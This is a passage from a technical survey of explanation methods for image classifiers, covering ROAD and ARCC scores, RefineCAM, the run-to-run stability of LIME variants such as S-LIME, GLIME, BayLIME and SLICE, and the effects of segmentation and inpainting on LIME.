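where $K$ is a set of fractions. Domeniconi and colleagues use 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. High scores are good.

Suppose the probabilities in the dog example stayed the same with this kind of filling. Removing the least important region first gives 0.90 and then 0.60. Removing the most important first gives 0.30 and then 0.10. The differences are 0.60 and 0.50, and the ROAD score is their average, 0.55. The reverse ranking would get −0.55, and random rankings would average 0. Both images in each comparison have lost the same number of pixels, so any general harm from the damage cancels out, but only partly, because one order may leave a compact hole and the other many small ones.

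In tests by Domeniconi and colleagues, HalfCAM got a low ROAD score, as did a map of random values and a map that was 1 at all but one pixel. But ROAD uses only the order of the pixels, so a Grad-CAM++ heatmap's score stayed at 0.71 when they raised its values to the power of 1/8, which turns 0.1 into 0.75 and fills the picture with colour. They therefore propose ARCC, which is ADCC with ROAD in place of Average Drop. Raising the heatmap's values to the same power lowered its ARCC score from 0.83 to 0.63.

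On a synthetic dataset of shapes, ARCC agreed with the reference explanations better than any other measure did. Those explanations marked the whole shape and nothing else, which favors measures that penalize spread-out heatmaps. On FunnyBirds, where the reference explanations come largely from the effect of removing parts of the bird, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well.

Average Drop ranked last on both FunnyBirds and the shapes, which may be partly due to the version used. The formula printed in the paper divides the drop in probability by the masked image's probability instead of the full image's, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 counts as 700% instead of 88%. Average Drop's failure on Fake-CAM does not depend on which probability is the divisor.

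### Combining layers, and the newest comparisons

Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM normally use the last convolutional layer. Its coarse grid also limits them in masking tests, because they cannot rank pixels finely within a cell. Poly-CAM combines the class information in late layers with the finer grids of earlier ones. *T-TAME* (Ntrougkas, Gkalelis and Mezaris, 2024) explains that the method takes feature maps from several layers, enlarges them to the finest grid among them, and merges them in a cascade. This requires several forward passes.

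Eshghi and colleagues review a comparison from the Poly-CAM paper that tests several methods on VGG-16 and ImageNet under the same deletion and insertion protocol. Poly-CAM and LayerCAM, another method that can use earlier layers, improved deletion while keeping insertion high. Finer detail therefore doesn't have to reduce faithfulness, at least as these tests measure it. Newer methods did not consistently do better on both measures.

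RefineCAM, which Domeniconi and colleagues published in 2026, combines layers in a simpler way. It computes a heatmap at each of several layers with any existing CAM method, enlarges the heatmaps to the size of the image, multiplies them pixel by pixel, and rescales the product. A pixel stays bright only if it scores well at every layer. With four layers, a pixel rated 0.8 at each layer has a product of 0.41 before rescaling, and one rated 0.5 has a product of 0.06. Multiplying the heatmaps can remove noise, but it also loses any area that one of the layers missed.

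Domeniconi and colleagues tested RefineCAM on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives each method's average ARCC at the earliest layer they used, followed by its score with RefineCAM. Swin-Tiny is a vision transformer, and the other three models are convolutional networks.

| | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | Swin-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.37 → 0.51 | 0.15 → 0.07 | 0.47 → 0.65 |
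| LayerCAM | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.30 → 0.27 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
| Score-CAM | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.37 → 0.54 | 0.41 → 0.50 | 0.34 → 0.35 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.44 → 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.57 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.42 → 0.48 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.28 → 0.19 | 0.39 → 0.36 |
| LIME | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

No method scores best on every network. Without RefineCAM, the best CAM method is ShapleyCAM on VGG-11, LayerCAM on ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, and Score-CAM, the oldest of the three, on Swin-Tiny. RefineCAM raises 13 of the 20 scores and lowers the other seven, including four of the five on Swin-Tiny, the transformer. RefineCAM's multiplication also makes heatmaps sparser, which by itself improves the complexity part of ARCC, so some of the gains may not reflect greater faithfulness. Scores vary widely between images, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 in most cases,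 so a method with a better average will still score worse on many images.

Guided Grad-CAM's results suggest caution about ARCC. The method ranks second among the unrefined CAM methods on VGG-11 and ResNet-18, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its pictures hardly change when random numbers replace the network's weights. Objects are often found where there are edges, so a picture of edges can do well in a masking test without reflecting what a particular network learned.

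LIME scores low throughout, but two of ARCC's three parts don't measure which regions the classifier needed. Coherency lowers LIME's score especially, because it compares heatmaps from two separate runs, and some of the disagreement may come from LIME's random sampling rather than the change to the image.

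## Whether repeated runs of LIME agree

LIME hides a new random selection of regions in each run, so its explanation can change even when the image, classifier and settings stay the same. Grad-CAM, by contrast, produces the same heatmap every time for a given image and network. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, ran LIME three times with 100 samples on a photograph that the Inception network labels "Bernese mountain dog", and the three explanations were noticeably different. Someone who sees only one run can't tell which highlighted regions would appear again in another.

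### Why two runs differ

LIME estimates each region's weight from a random sample of masks, much as a poll estimates public opinion from a sample of voters. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the part of the classifier's output that the linear surrogate cannot fit. With $n$ equally weighted samples, $d$ regions and no ridge penalty, the standard error of a weight (its typical distance from the value LIME converges to) is roughly

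$$\frac{2s}{\sqrt{n-d}}.$$

The $d$ appears because the regression uses up about one sample for every weight it estimates. Suppose an image has 72 regions, $s$ is 0.2, and two regions would get weights of 0.06 and 0.05 with unlimited samples. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the results are as follows.

| Samples | Standard error of each weight | Chance that one run reverses the order | Chance that two runs disagree about the order |
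|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.076 | 46% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 30% | 42% |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 4% | 8% |

With 100 samples, the error is larger than the weights, so a run can easily get their signs wrong. The default of 1,000 is enough to show that both regions matter, but not which matters more. If they are the fifth and sixth most important regions, LIME's usual display of the top five will show one of them in some runs and the other in the rest. Once the number of samples is large, halving the error takes about four times as many.

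Lasso, which the original LIME paper used to select regions, is another source of error. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, applied it to the noiseless model $y=x_1+0.75x_2+0.7x_3$. Ordinary regression would recover the three coefficients exactly from a few samples, but lasso with 1,000 samples picked $x_3$ before $x_2$ in about 20% of runs. The order varies because lasso adds features one at a time, starting with those that correlate most strongly with the output, and these correlations depend on which samples are drawn.

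Weighting samples by their closeness to the original image can make repeated runs of LIME agree much less. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, analyze a version in which a mask with $h$ hidden regions has the weight $e^{-h/\sigma^2}$, where the kernel width $\sigma$ is 0.25. Each hidden region then divides the weight by about nine million. In an image with only 20 regions, a typical mask hides ten and has a weight of about $10^{-70}$, and only one mask in 50,000 hides fewer than two. Because almost all the samples have negligible weight, the ridge penalty dominates the fit and pushes every region's coefficient towards zero. On ImageNet photographs, the top 20 regions from different runs had an average Jaccard index of about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 samples, while two random lists of 20 out of 40 regions would score about 0.33.

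This finding does not apply to the software's default settings. Tan and colleagues measured closeness by straight-line distance, which they describe as the recommended setting for images, but Garreau and Mardaoui describe cosine distance as the default. With cosine distance and 72 regions, about 95% of masks have weights between 0.32 and 0.68, and 1,000 masks provide roughly as much information as 960 equally weighted ones. Under the defaults, then, runs disagree mostly because there are too few samples for a classifier that is not additive.

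### Measuring agreement

The Jaccard index compares lists of top regions and ignores the order within them. Spearman's rank correlation compares two complete rankings. If $\delta_j$ is the difference between region $j$'s ranks in the two runs, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_j\delta_j^2}{d(d^2-1)},$$

which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and 0 on average for unrelated ones. Kendall's W extends the comparison to any number of runs. With $R_j$ for the sum of region $j$'s ranks over $m$ runs, and $\bar R$ for the mean of these sums,

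$$W=\frac{12\sum_j(R_j-\bar R)^2}{m^2(d^3-d)}.$$

It runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. Suppose three runs rank four regions like this:

| | Head | Body | Grass | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Run 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Run 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum of ranks | 4 | 5 | 10 | 11 |

The mean sum is 7.5, the squared differences from it add up to 37, and $W$ is 12×37/(9×60), or 0.82. The rank correlation is 0.8 between the first two runs and 0.6 between the last two. Swapping grass and sky lowers both measures as much as swapping head and body, although few users would care about the order of two unimportant regions. Zhao and colleagues therefore also use a measure that counts changes in a region's rank in proportion to its average weight.

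*OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) describes two further indices that Visani and colleagues proposed that year. The Variables Stability Index checks whether repeated runs select the same features, and the Coefficients Stability Index whether a feature's coefficients are statistically equal across runs. Runs that always select the same five regions but give them very different weights score high on the first index and low on the second. *OptiLIME* uses the indices to choose a kernel width that balances stability against how well the surrogate fits. Zhou and colleagues point out that this does not make LIME more stable at any given width.

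### Drawing enough samples

S-LIME keeps adding samples until a repeat run would probably select the same features. It works in these steps:

1. Draw $n$ samples and run lasso, which selects one feature at a time. At each selection, find the two features that correlate most strongly with the part of the output not yet explained.
2. Accept the stronger one if its lead over the other exceeds $z_\alpha\sqrt{2V/n}$, where $V$ is the estimated variance of the difference for a single sample, and $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 if the user accepts a 5% risk of a reversal.
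3. Otherwise, increase the number of samples to $n(z_\alpha/z)^2$, where $z$ is the lead divided by $\sqrt{2V/n}$, and start again.
4. Stop after selecting the desired number of features, or when $n$ reaches a set maximum.

The factor 2 allows for sampling error in both the present run and the repeat run. If the lead gives a $z$ of 0.8 with 1,000 samples, step 3 raises the number of samples to about 4,200. Without the maximum, the procedure would never stop when two features are equally important.

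Zhou and colleagues ran S-LIME 20 times on each of 50 cases from a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, allowing up to 10,000 samples. The average Jaccard index for the top five features was 0.84, against 0.80 for LIME with 1,000 samples. For a model that predicted sepsis from hospital records with 600 features, they allowed S-LIME up to 100,000 samples, and the index was 0.99, against 0.34 for LIME. The gain was probably much larger there because 1,000 samples are very few for 600 features. They did not test S-LIME on images, but an image split into many small superpixels would pose a similar problem.

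In *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) aim to get more out of a given number of samples. They argue that purely random masks may cover the range of the classifier's outputs too thinly for a regression to work. The earlier shape detector would have this problem if its shape spanned ten superpixels. Stratified sampling divides the possible masks into groups, draws from each, and uses adjustment factors to keep the estimate unbiased.

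Both methods reduce random error but not the systematic errors in what LIME measures. They make an explanation dominated by noise more faithful, but no more accurate than LIME would be with unlimited samples.

### GLIME: drawing the masks that count

Tan and colleagues' remedy for tiny weights is to build them into the sampling. Instead of drawing all masks equally often and then discounting most of them, GLIME draws each mask with a probability proportional to its weight and counts every sample fully. In the version called GLIME-Binomial, each region stays visible with probability

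$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1/\sigma^2}},$$

independently of the others. With unlimited samples this gives the same result as LIME, but it gets there faster because it spends no forward passes on masks that hardly count, and the ridge penalty no longer outweighs the data. Tan and colleagues' bound on the samples LIME needs contains the factor $2^{8d}$, which their bound for GLIME-Binomial does not. Garreau and Mardaoui's bound for cosine weights without a ridge penalty has no such factor either, so the theoretical advantage applies mainly to LIME with straight-line distance.

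The next table shows the average Jaccard index for the top 20 regions on ImageNet photographs. The second column follows from the formula above.

| Kernel width $\sigma$ | Chance that a mask hides a given region | GLIME-Binomial, 128 samples | GLIME-Binomial, 1,024 samples | GLIME-Gauss, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.00001% | 0.952 | 0.998 | 0.911 |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 0.596 | 0.772 | 0.912 |
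| 1 | 27% | 0.533 | 0.725 | 0.915 |
| 5 | 49% | 0.493 | 0.661 | 0.910 |

The almost perfect agreement in the top row is suspicious. If the experiment followed the formula, then for an image with 40 regions, more than 99% of runs with 1,024 samples would never hide any region. In those runs the classifier would see only the original photograph, so they would all give the same result and contain no information about the regions.

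The bottom row is more useful for judging ordinary LIME. At that width, GLIME-Binomial hides each region almost half the time and weights all samples equally, which is close to LIME with its default cosine weights. An index of 0.661 means two runs share about 16 of their top 20 regions.

GLIME-Gauss adds normally distributed noise to the image instead of hiding regions. It needs no replacement colour, and the agreement between runs barely depends on the kernel width. But with weak noise it measures how sensitive the classifier is to small changes, as a gradient does, so it has the same problem with saturation.

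Tan and colleagues also report that GLIME's surrogates fit better than LIME's. At widths of 0.25 and 0.5, LIME's $R^2$ (the share of the variation in the output that the surrogate explains) was close to zero. However, each method's $R^2$ is measured on its own samples, and a network is easier to imitate when the changes to the image are small. The better fit is good evidence that the surrogate describes the network's response to those changes, but it doesn't show which regions the prediction depends on.

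### Using other data or prior knowledge

DLIME, which Zafar and Khan proposed in 2019, replaces LIME's random samples with real training examples. It clusters the training data, finds the cluster nearest to the case being explained, and fits a linear model to the examples in that cluster. Repeated runs agree perfectly because no step is random. However, Zhou and colleagues note that the method needs access to the training data, and that there may be few examples close to the case.

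This approach suits tables better than images. In a table of patients, every row has a value for blood pressure, so similar patients show how the model's output changes with blood pressure. But each photograph is divided into its own superpixels. Other dog photographs have no region that corresponds to "superpixel 17" of the photograph being explained, so they can't show what happens when that region is removed. Using single pixels as features would not help much, because the pixel that shows an ear in one photograph may show grass in another.

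BayLIME keeps the random masks but combines their result with a prior, an estimate of each region's importance from some other source. The surrogate becomes a Bayesian linear regression. For a single region that is visible in half of the masks, with the same weight $w$ for every sample, the final estimate is

$$\frac{\lambda\,\mu_0+\tfrac12\alpha wn\,\hat\beta}{\lambda+\tfrac12\alpha wn}.$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the prior estimate and $\hat\beta$ is the estimate from the samples. $\lambda$ measures confidence in the prior, and $\alpha$ is higher when the samples are less noisy. Zhao and colleagues tried ratios $\lambda/\alpha$ of 20 and 200. At a ratio of 200 and $w=1$, the prior makes up 80% of the estimate with 100 samples and 29% with 1,000. Runs agree more closely because they all use the same prior.

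In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, agreement between repeated runs of LIME, measured by Kendall's W, was very low with fewer than about 200 samples and then rose quickly as samples were added. BayLIME without an informative prior did no better than LIME. Priors from LIME explanations of similar cases improved agreement, especially when the prior had a large weight. The detailed results are for house prices, but Zhao and colleagues report the same patterns for images.

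The faithfulness test used two traffic-sign classifiers with a backdoor. An attacker creates a backdoor by training a network to give a wrong label whenever a small trigger pattern appears in the image, so the correct explanation of that label is the trigger. The prior came from NeuralCleanse, a tool that tries to reconstruct such triggers. Each score is the area shared by the highlighted region and the trigger, divided by the total area the two cover, averaged over 500 images.

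| | NeuralCleanse | LIME | BayLIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network (BadNet) | 0.000 | 0.385 | 0.406 |
| Second network (TrojanAttack) | 0.150 | 0.599 | 0.637 |

The gains in faithfulness over LIME are small, but they were measured against a known answer. The prior helped even on the first network, where NeuralCleanse missed the trigger completely, because NeuralCleanse's guess was close to the trigger and Zhao and colleagues had spread the prior's importance to neighbouring pixels. They also tried Grad-CAM heatmaps as priors, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs for each sample size. With 100 to 400 samples, BayLIME had better deletion and insertion scores than either LIME or Grad-CAM, though its lead over LIME shrank as the number of samples grew.

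A bad prior would make the runs agree on a bad explanation. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that BayLIME could then be "consistently and robustly bad", but argue that discarding evidence without a reason to distrust it would be unwise. Their argument is reasonable when the prior comes from a well-tested tool, but using Grad-CAM as the prior means accepting the errors caused by using one weight per feature map.

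### SLICE: blurring regions and dropping unstable ones

A region's sign can change as well as its rank, so the same region can support the class in one run and count against it in the next. Bora, Terhörst and colleagues (2024) try to prevent this in *SLICE* with two changes to LIME.

The first is to blur the selected regions instead of blacking them out. For each image and classifier, SLICE tries several blur strengths and keeps the one that gives the linear surrogate the best fit. It measures fit by the adjusted $R^2$, which penalizes larger numbers of regions.

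The second change removes regions with uncertain signs. SLICE makes 10,000 new datasets by drawing repeatedly from the recorded samples, fits a surrogate to each, and estimates the probability $p$ that a region's weight is positive. The sign entropy is

$$H=-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The entropy of the sign of a region's weight is 0 if the sign never changes, 0.47 if the weight is positive 90% of the time, and 1 if both signs are equally likely. SLICE drops every region with an entropy above 0 and repeats the procedure with the others until only stable regions remain.

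Bora and colleagues compared SLICE with LIME and BayLIME over 20 runs per image, on 50 photographs from each of two datasets, with two networks, Inception and ResNet-50. Their consistency score, which runs from 0 to 1, multiplies one minus the average sign entropy by a measure of ranking similarity that, at their setting, depends mostly on the top region. The supplement to *SLICE* reports median gains over LIME of 0.60 to 0.76 across the four network and dataset combinations, with SLICE scoring higher in 199 of 200 comparisons. The first factor in the score is higher when signs change less between runs, and the elimination step is designed to remove sign changes. But blur alone came within 0.01 to 0.02 of the full method on ResNet-50 and within about 0.2 on Inception, while elimination alone fell short by more than 0.5 on both.

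Blur probably works so well because it changes the image very little. The classifier's response to small changes is close to linear, which leaves less unexplained variation to disturb the estimates. But Bora and colleagues' blur averages over windows of only 5×5 pixels, so a dog's head is still recognizable after blurring. SLICE therefore estimates the effect of losing some of the head's fine detail, rather than the effect of removing the head, which is what LIME estimates.

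This also affects the SLICE paper's main test of faithfulness, which blurs or restores regions in order of importance. The test uses SLICE's own blur, while LIME's rankings came from blacking regions out. SLICE did better than LIME, but the median differences in probability were only 0.001 to 0.01. In the usual deletion and insertion tests, SLICE's median advantages were 0.002 to 0.01, and it did worse than LIME in 48 of 200 comparisons on insertion and 11 of 200 on deletion. BayLIME with a Grad-CAM prior did worse than LIME in most of the blur tests, which conflicts with Zhao and colleagues' results.

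Bandyopadhyay, Bindra and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of 'SLICE'*, confirmed that SLICE is more consistent than LIME but disputed that it is more faithful. LIME's regions often overlapped more with the outlines of the objects than SLICE's did. This overlap measures localization, so it doesn't show which method is more faithful. The original evidence is also inconclusive, because the differences were small and the evaluation used SLICE's own blur.

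A successor, *BELIEF* (Bora, Terhörst and colleagues, 2025), builds a preference for stable signs into the regression and drops regions while fitting. The paper reports that the method is about as consistent and faithful as SLICE and takes much less time.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

The simplest way to make LIME repeatable is to fix the random seed, the number that determines which masks the software draws. Every run then uses the same masks and gives the same explanation, so all the measures above show perfect agreement, but the sampling error remains. In the earlier example with 1,000 samples, a fixed seed would have a 30% chance of putting the two regions in the wrong order, and if it did, every run would repeat the mistake. Running LIME with ten different seeds and averaging the weights is more informative. The average is about as accurate as one run with ten times the samples,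 and the spread between the runs shows which differences between weights are large compared with the sampling error.

Even unlimited samples do not guarantee a correct explanation. With mean-colour replacement, the patch of blue sky from the earlier example would get a weight near zero in every run. Grad-CAM involves no sampling, so its errors are the same in every run.

Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement. If a region has a positive weight in one run and a negative weight in the next, at least one run has the wrong sign for the quantity LIME estimates, and a user who sees only one run may be misled. SLICE drops such regions, which avoids showing an unreliable sign, but a viewer then can't tell whether a dropped region was unimportant or had an effect that depended on what else was visible.

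## How the choice of regions and their replacement changes LIME

LIME's weights converge to values that depend partly on how the image is divided into regions and what fills the hidden ones, so a user who changes either is measuring a different quantity.

### Segmentation compared with other settings

Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, tested how much the division into superpixels matters for a network that detects malaria in blood cells. On 85 images of infected cells, they compared LIME's top superpixel with the area a person had marked as the sign of infection. The Jaccard index averaged 0.52 with standard quickshift and 0.89 after its settings were tuned. SLIC reached 0.96. However, they tuned the settings to maximize this index, so the results mainly show how well each algorithm can be made to outline a parasite. An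 index of 0.96 is also surprisingly high for a small spot marked by hand, so the calculation may have counted shared background as agreement.

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, separated the effect of segmentation from that of other settings. They recombined the parts of LIME, SHAP, RISE (which averages the classifier's output over random masks) and two similar methods in more than 300 ways. They tested these combinations on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, using close to a billion forward passes. Their score is the insertion score minus the deletion score, in percent, so random rankings would average 0. The table shows results for LIME's linear regression, averaged over the settings not named in each row.

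| Setting | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the regions | 7×7 grid → SLIC with about 49 regions | 15.0 → 17.4 |
| Values inside a SLIC region | one value → gradual transitions to the neighbours | 17.4 → 18.2 |
| Type of mask, 400 samples | very few or nearly all regions hidden → each hidden at random | 15.6 → 24.1 |
| Number of random masks | 50 → 400 → at least 4,000 | 6.8 → 24.1 → 25.8 |

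With SLIC regions and one value per region, LIME's regression and the formulas of SHAP, RISE and a third method all scored between 17.1 and 18.0. Segmentation therefore had more influence than the formula, which most papers try to improve, and the masks had more influence than either. With 50 masks, the regression has to estimate 49 weights and a constant from 50 samples, so it has no extra samples to average out errors. RISE's simple averages scored 16.0 with the same number of masks.

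Since both divisions had about 49 regions, SLIC's advantage over the grid must come from the shape of its regions. SLIC's borders follow edges in the picture, so its regions are less likely to mix parts of the object with the background.

### Regions that follow objects

Superpixels follow colour, so a spotted dog can end up in a dozen pieces that mean nothing to a viewer. DSEG-LIME, which Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, introduced, uses regions shaped like objects instead:

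1. Segment Anything (SAM), a large network trained to outline objects of any kind, proposes outlines across the whole image. These often overlap, as when it outlines both a car and its door.
2. The software discards segments of fewer than 500 pixels and arranges the others in a tree. A segment goes below another if the larger one covers most of it, so the door goes below the car.
3. The segments at the top of the tree become LIME's regions, and leftover pixels join the nearest one.
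4. LIME runs as usual. The user can then split the regions with the highest weights into their parts and run it again.

Knab and colleagues tested the method on 100 images with the network EfficientNetB4, using 256 samples and mean-colour replacement. They tuned four ordinary algorithms to produce about as many regions as SAM, which averaged 21. Among these, Felzenszwalb's algorithm merges similar neighbouring pixels, and watershed grows regions outwards from starting points until they meet at edges.

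| | DSEG | SLIC | Quickshift | Felzenszwalb | Watershed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images whose prediction changes when the highlighted regions are hidden | 72 | 39 | 33 | 43 | 44 |
| Images whose prediction survives when only those regions are visible | 77 | 74 | 68 | 71 | 79 |
| Standard deviation of the weights over 16 runs | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Size of the highlighted area (compactness) | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
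| Average rating by people, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 3.01 | 1.99 | 3.25 | 2.59 |

DSEG is far ahead only in the top row and the ratings. Its lead over SLIC in the top row is 33 images here, but it was only 16 on ResNet-101, 8 on a vision transformer and 3 on ConvNeXt. The lead also shrank to 6 images when Knab and colleagues split the most important objects into parts. The prediction then changed for 45 images with DSEG and 39 with SLIC, although the highlighted area was almost as large as before.

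A likely reason is that hiding a whole dog removes all the evidence for "dog", whereas hiding its head leaves the body. In their survey of LIME variants, Knab and colleagues warn that researchers often choose metrics that confirm their claims, and this metric favours regions that contain entire objects. Such regions reveal less about which part of the object mattered. In a picture of a cross between a horse and a zebra, which the network labels "zebra", the whole-object version highlights the entire animal, and only the version with parts picks out the zebra-like pattern.

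The ratings came from 87 people, 28 of whom worked or lived near the research group. The participants judged how well each picture explained the predicted class. They could not know what the network had used, so their ratings measure how sensible an explanation looks. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that intuitive explanations may not reflect how a model works.

When the number of regions was held equal, using object-shaped regions hardly changed how much the weights varied between runs. On ResNet-101, DSEG's weights varied slightly more than those of the other segmentation methods. In a different test, Knab and colleagues ran SLICE with DSEG and quickshift regions. On average, the weights of 2.6 DSEG regions changed sign between runs, compared with 31.3 for quickshift. But quickshift produced many more regions, so it is unclear whether DSEG had fewer sign changes because its regions follow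 objects or because there were fewer of them.

### Scanned documents

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate the two. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories. They explained its decisions about invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and which the network often confuses. Besides quickshift and SLIC, they tried plain grids, the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text, and those boxes combined with a grid that divides the background between them. LIME replaced hidden regions with black.

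In the table, agreement is the average rank correlation between runs. The last column is calculated from the two before it and is the equivalent of Pihlgren and Främling's score.

| Regions | Agreement | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.080 | 0.073 | 0.007 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.374 | 0.089 | 0.285 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.975 | 0.589 | 0.126 | 0.463 |
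| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.764 | 0.031 | 0.733 |
| Text boxes, background as one region | 0.875 | 0.179 | 0.359 | −0.180 |
| Text boxes, background in a 4×4 grid | 0.843 | 0.522 | 0.133 | 0.389 |
| Text boxes, background in a 10×10 grid | 0.763 | 0.389 | 0.084 | 0.305 |
| Text boxes, background in a 20×10 grid | 0.688 | 0.304 | 0.086 | 0.218 |
| Text boxes, background in a 30×10 grid | 0.615 | 0.266 | 0.090 | 0.176 |

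The plain 4×4 grid had the highest agreement between runs, although it cuts through words and tables. It has only 16 regions, so LIME has few weights to estimate. In the bottom four rows, the text boxes stay the same while the background grid gets finer, and agreement falls from 0.843 to 0.615. With a 10×10 grid or finer, runs agree less than with SLIC. Agreement therefore seems to depend mainly on the number of regions, which fits the finding that DSEG's regions were no more stable than others when the number of regions was equal.

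Quickshift's insertion score is almost the same as its deletion score of 0.073, which means its ranking is hardly better than a random one. The deletion score is good because the network's probability drops sharply once a little of the image is blacked out, whatever the order.

Text boxes alone did best on both insertion and deletion, which Telnoff and colleagues take as evidence that meaningful regions give more faithful explanations. The other rows make this less certain. Adding text boxes to the 4×4 grid made all three measures slightly worse, and adding the background as a single region to the text boxes gave the worst result. Much of the advantage of text boxes alone may come from the fact that LIME never hides the background, so the network always receives a mostly normal page. The explanation then shows which text mattered on an otherwise intact page, but not whether the network used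 lines, margins or logos outside the text boxes.

The surrogate's fit is also hard to compare across types of region. Its $R^2$ was 0.557 with text boxes and 0.508 with the 4×4 grid, but it was higher with quickshift (0.389) than with SLIC (0.218), even though quickshift's agreement was much poorer. Telnoff and colleagues used no ridge penalty, so with many regions the regression may have partly fitted noise.

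In their most useful test, Telnoff and colleagues looked for a known shortcut. Many RVL-CDIP pages carry identification codes specific to their category, and earlier studies found that networks rely on these codes for 25% to 50% of predictions and that covering the codes lowers accuracy. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages by hand. With text boxes as regions, LIME ranked the code as the most important region on 15 of them. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions, the number LIME usually displays, on only five of those 15 pages. A person looking at that display would have missed the code on the other ten, where its average rank was about 39 and on one page it was 71st.

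By Garreau and Mardaoui's analysis, a superpixel that contains the whole code gets full weight however much background it includes. This contradicts Telnoff and colleagues' explanation that SLIC dilutes the small code's weight by merging it with the surrounding background. The code loses weight when superpixel borders cut it into pieces. If there are four pieces and the network needs them all together, each gets only an eighth of the full weight, which random error can easily hide among dozens of other regions.

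The check covers only 15 pages, all of them pages where LIME with text boxes had ranked the code first. The paper does not report how often LIME with SLIC regions ranked a code highly when LIME with text boxes did not, or whether covering the code changed the prediction on these pages. Even so, the check shows that two reasonable ways of dividing the same page can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the classifier relies on a shortcut.

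### Filling hidden regions with plausible content

The choice of regions also affects how well a replacement colour hides them. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) tested eight ways of colouring hidden superpixels and measured how much the probability of the top class changed. LIME's default, which fills each region with its mean colour, hid less information than using any single colour for all regions. The difference grew with the number of regions, because smaller regions are more uniform and their mean colour is closer to the original.

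A single colour hides more but produces images unlike those in the training data. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, show a photograph of a freight car that a network recognizes with a probability of 0.83. When they greyed out parts of the background and left the car visible, the probability fell to 0.003. LIME would attribute this drop to the background, although the grey patches themselves may have caused it. The network assigned about a fifth of 100,000 greyed samples, made from 200 images, to just three classes: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and a type of mushroom.

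Agarwal and Nguyen's method, LIME-G, fills the hidden regions with an inpainting network, which is trained to complete photographs with missing parts. To check that inpainting removes objects, they first cut the birds out of 1,000 photographs, filled the holes in different ways, and had an Inception network classify the species. The network was right for 92.3% of the birds in the original photographs, 26.4% after blurring, 13.3% after greying out, 8.9% after inpainting and 4.4% after filling with random noise. Noise removed the birds most thoroughly, but only inpainting produced realistic pictures.

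On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, LIME-G lowered the deletion score from 0.136 to 0.117 and the localization error from 28.1% to 26.6%. The deletion result is fairly convincing because the test, like ordinary LIME, replaces removed pixels with a plain colour, so it doesn't favour LIME-G.

*Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) describes LILI, a method that uses a newer inpainting network, LaMa. In one example, a photograph of a plaster that the classifier labels "band-aid", LILI ranked the plaster highest. LIME did not do so with any of the eight replacement colours tested, which included black and several averages of the surroundings.

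Better inpainting can restore the object it was meant to remove. Quickshift often leaves a thin rim of an object outside the superpixel that covers it, and in a photograph of rose hips, this rim was enough for LaMa to paint the hips back in. LILI therefore enlarges each hidden region by a few pixels on every side. For a square region 22 pixels wide, adding 5 pixels on each side more than doubles the area. The enlarged region also covers the edges of neighbouring regions that the surrogate treats as visible, so part of a neighbour's effect can end up in the region's weight.

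Lindl and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It runs two sets of images through an Inception network and compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of 2,048 values near the network's output:

$$d^2=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

A lower distance means that the two sets of images are more alike. The comparison used 10,000 photographs and 50,000 masked versions of them. The distance was 6.7 for LILI, 30.5 for LIME with mean colours and 56.5 for LIME-G, so LILI's samples are the most realistic. But if a network restored every hidden object perfectly, the distance would be near zero and LIME would learn nothing from the samples. A low distance is therefore good only if the hidden content is gone.

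To compare the explanations, Lindl and colleagues used a saliency score. They cut out the smallest rectangle that contains everything above a chosen importance, enlarged it to full size and ran it through the classifier. If the rectangle covers a share $a$ of the image and the class gets probability $p$, the score is

$$s=\ln\max(a,0.05)-\ln p,$$

and the lowest score over 20 thresholds counts. A rectangle that covers 20% of the image and gets a probability of 0.9 scores −1.50. Lower is better. The test needs no replacement content, so it does not favour any of the fillers.

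| | Saliency score, no enlargement | 3 pixels | 5 pixels | 8 pixels | Agreement between runs |
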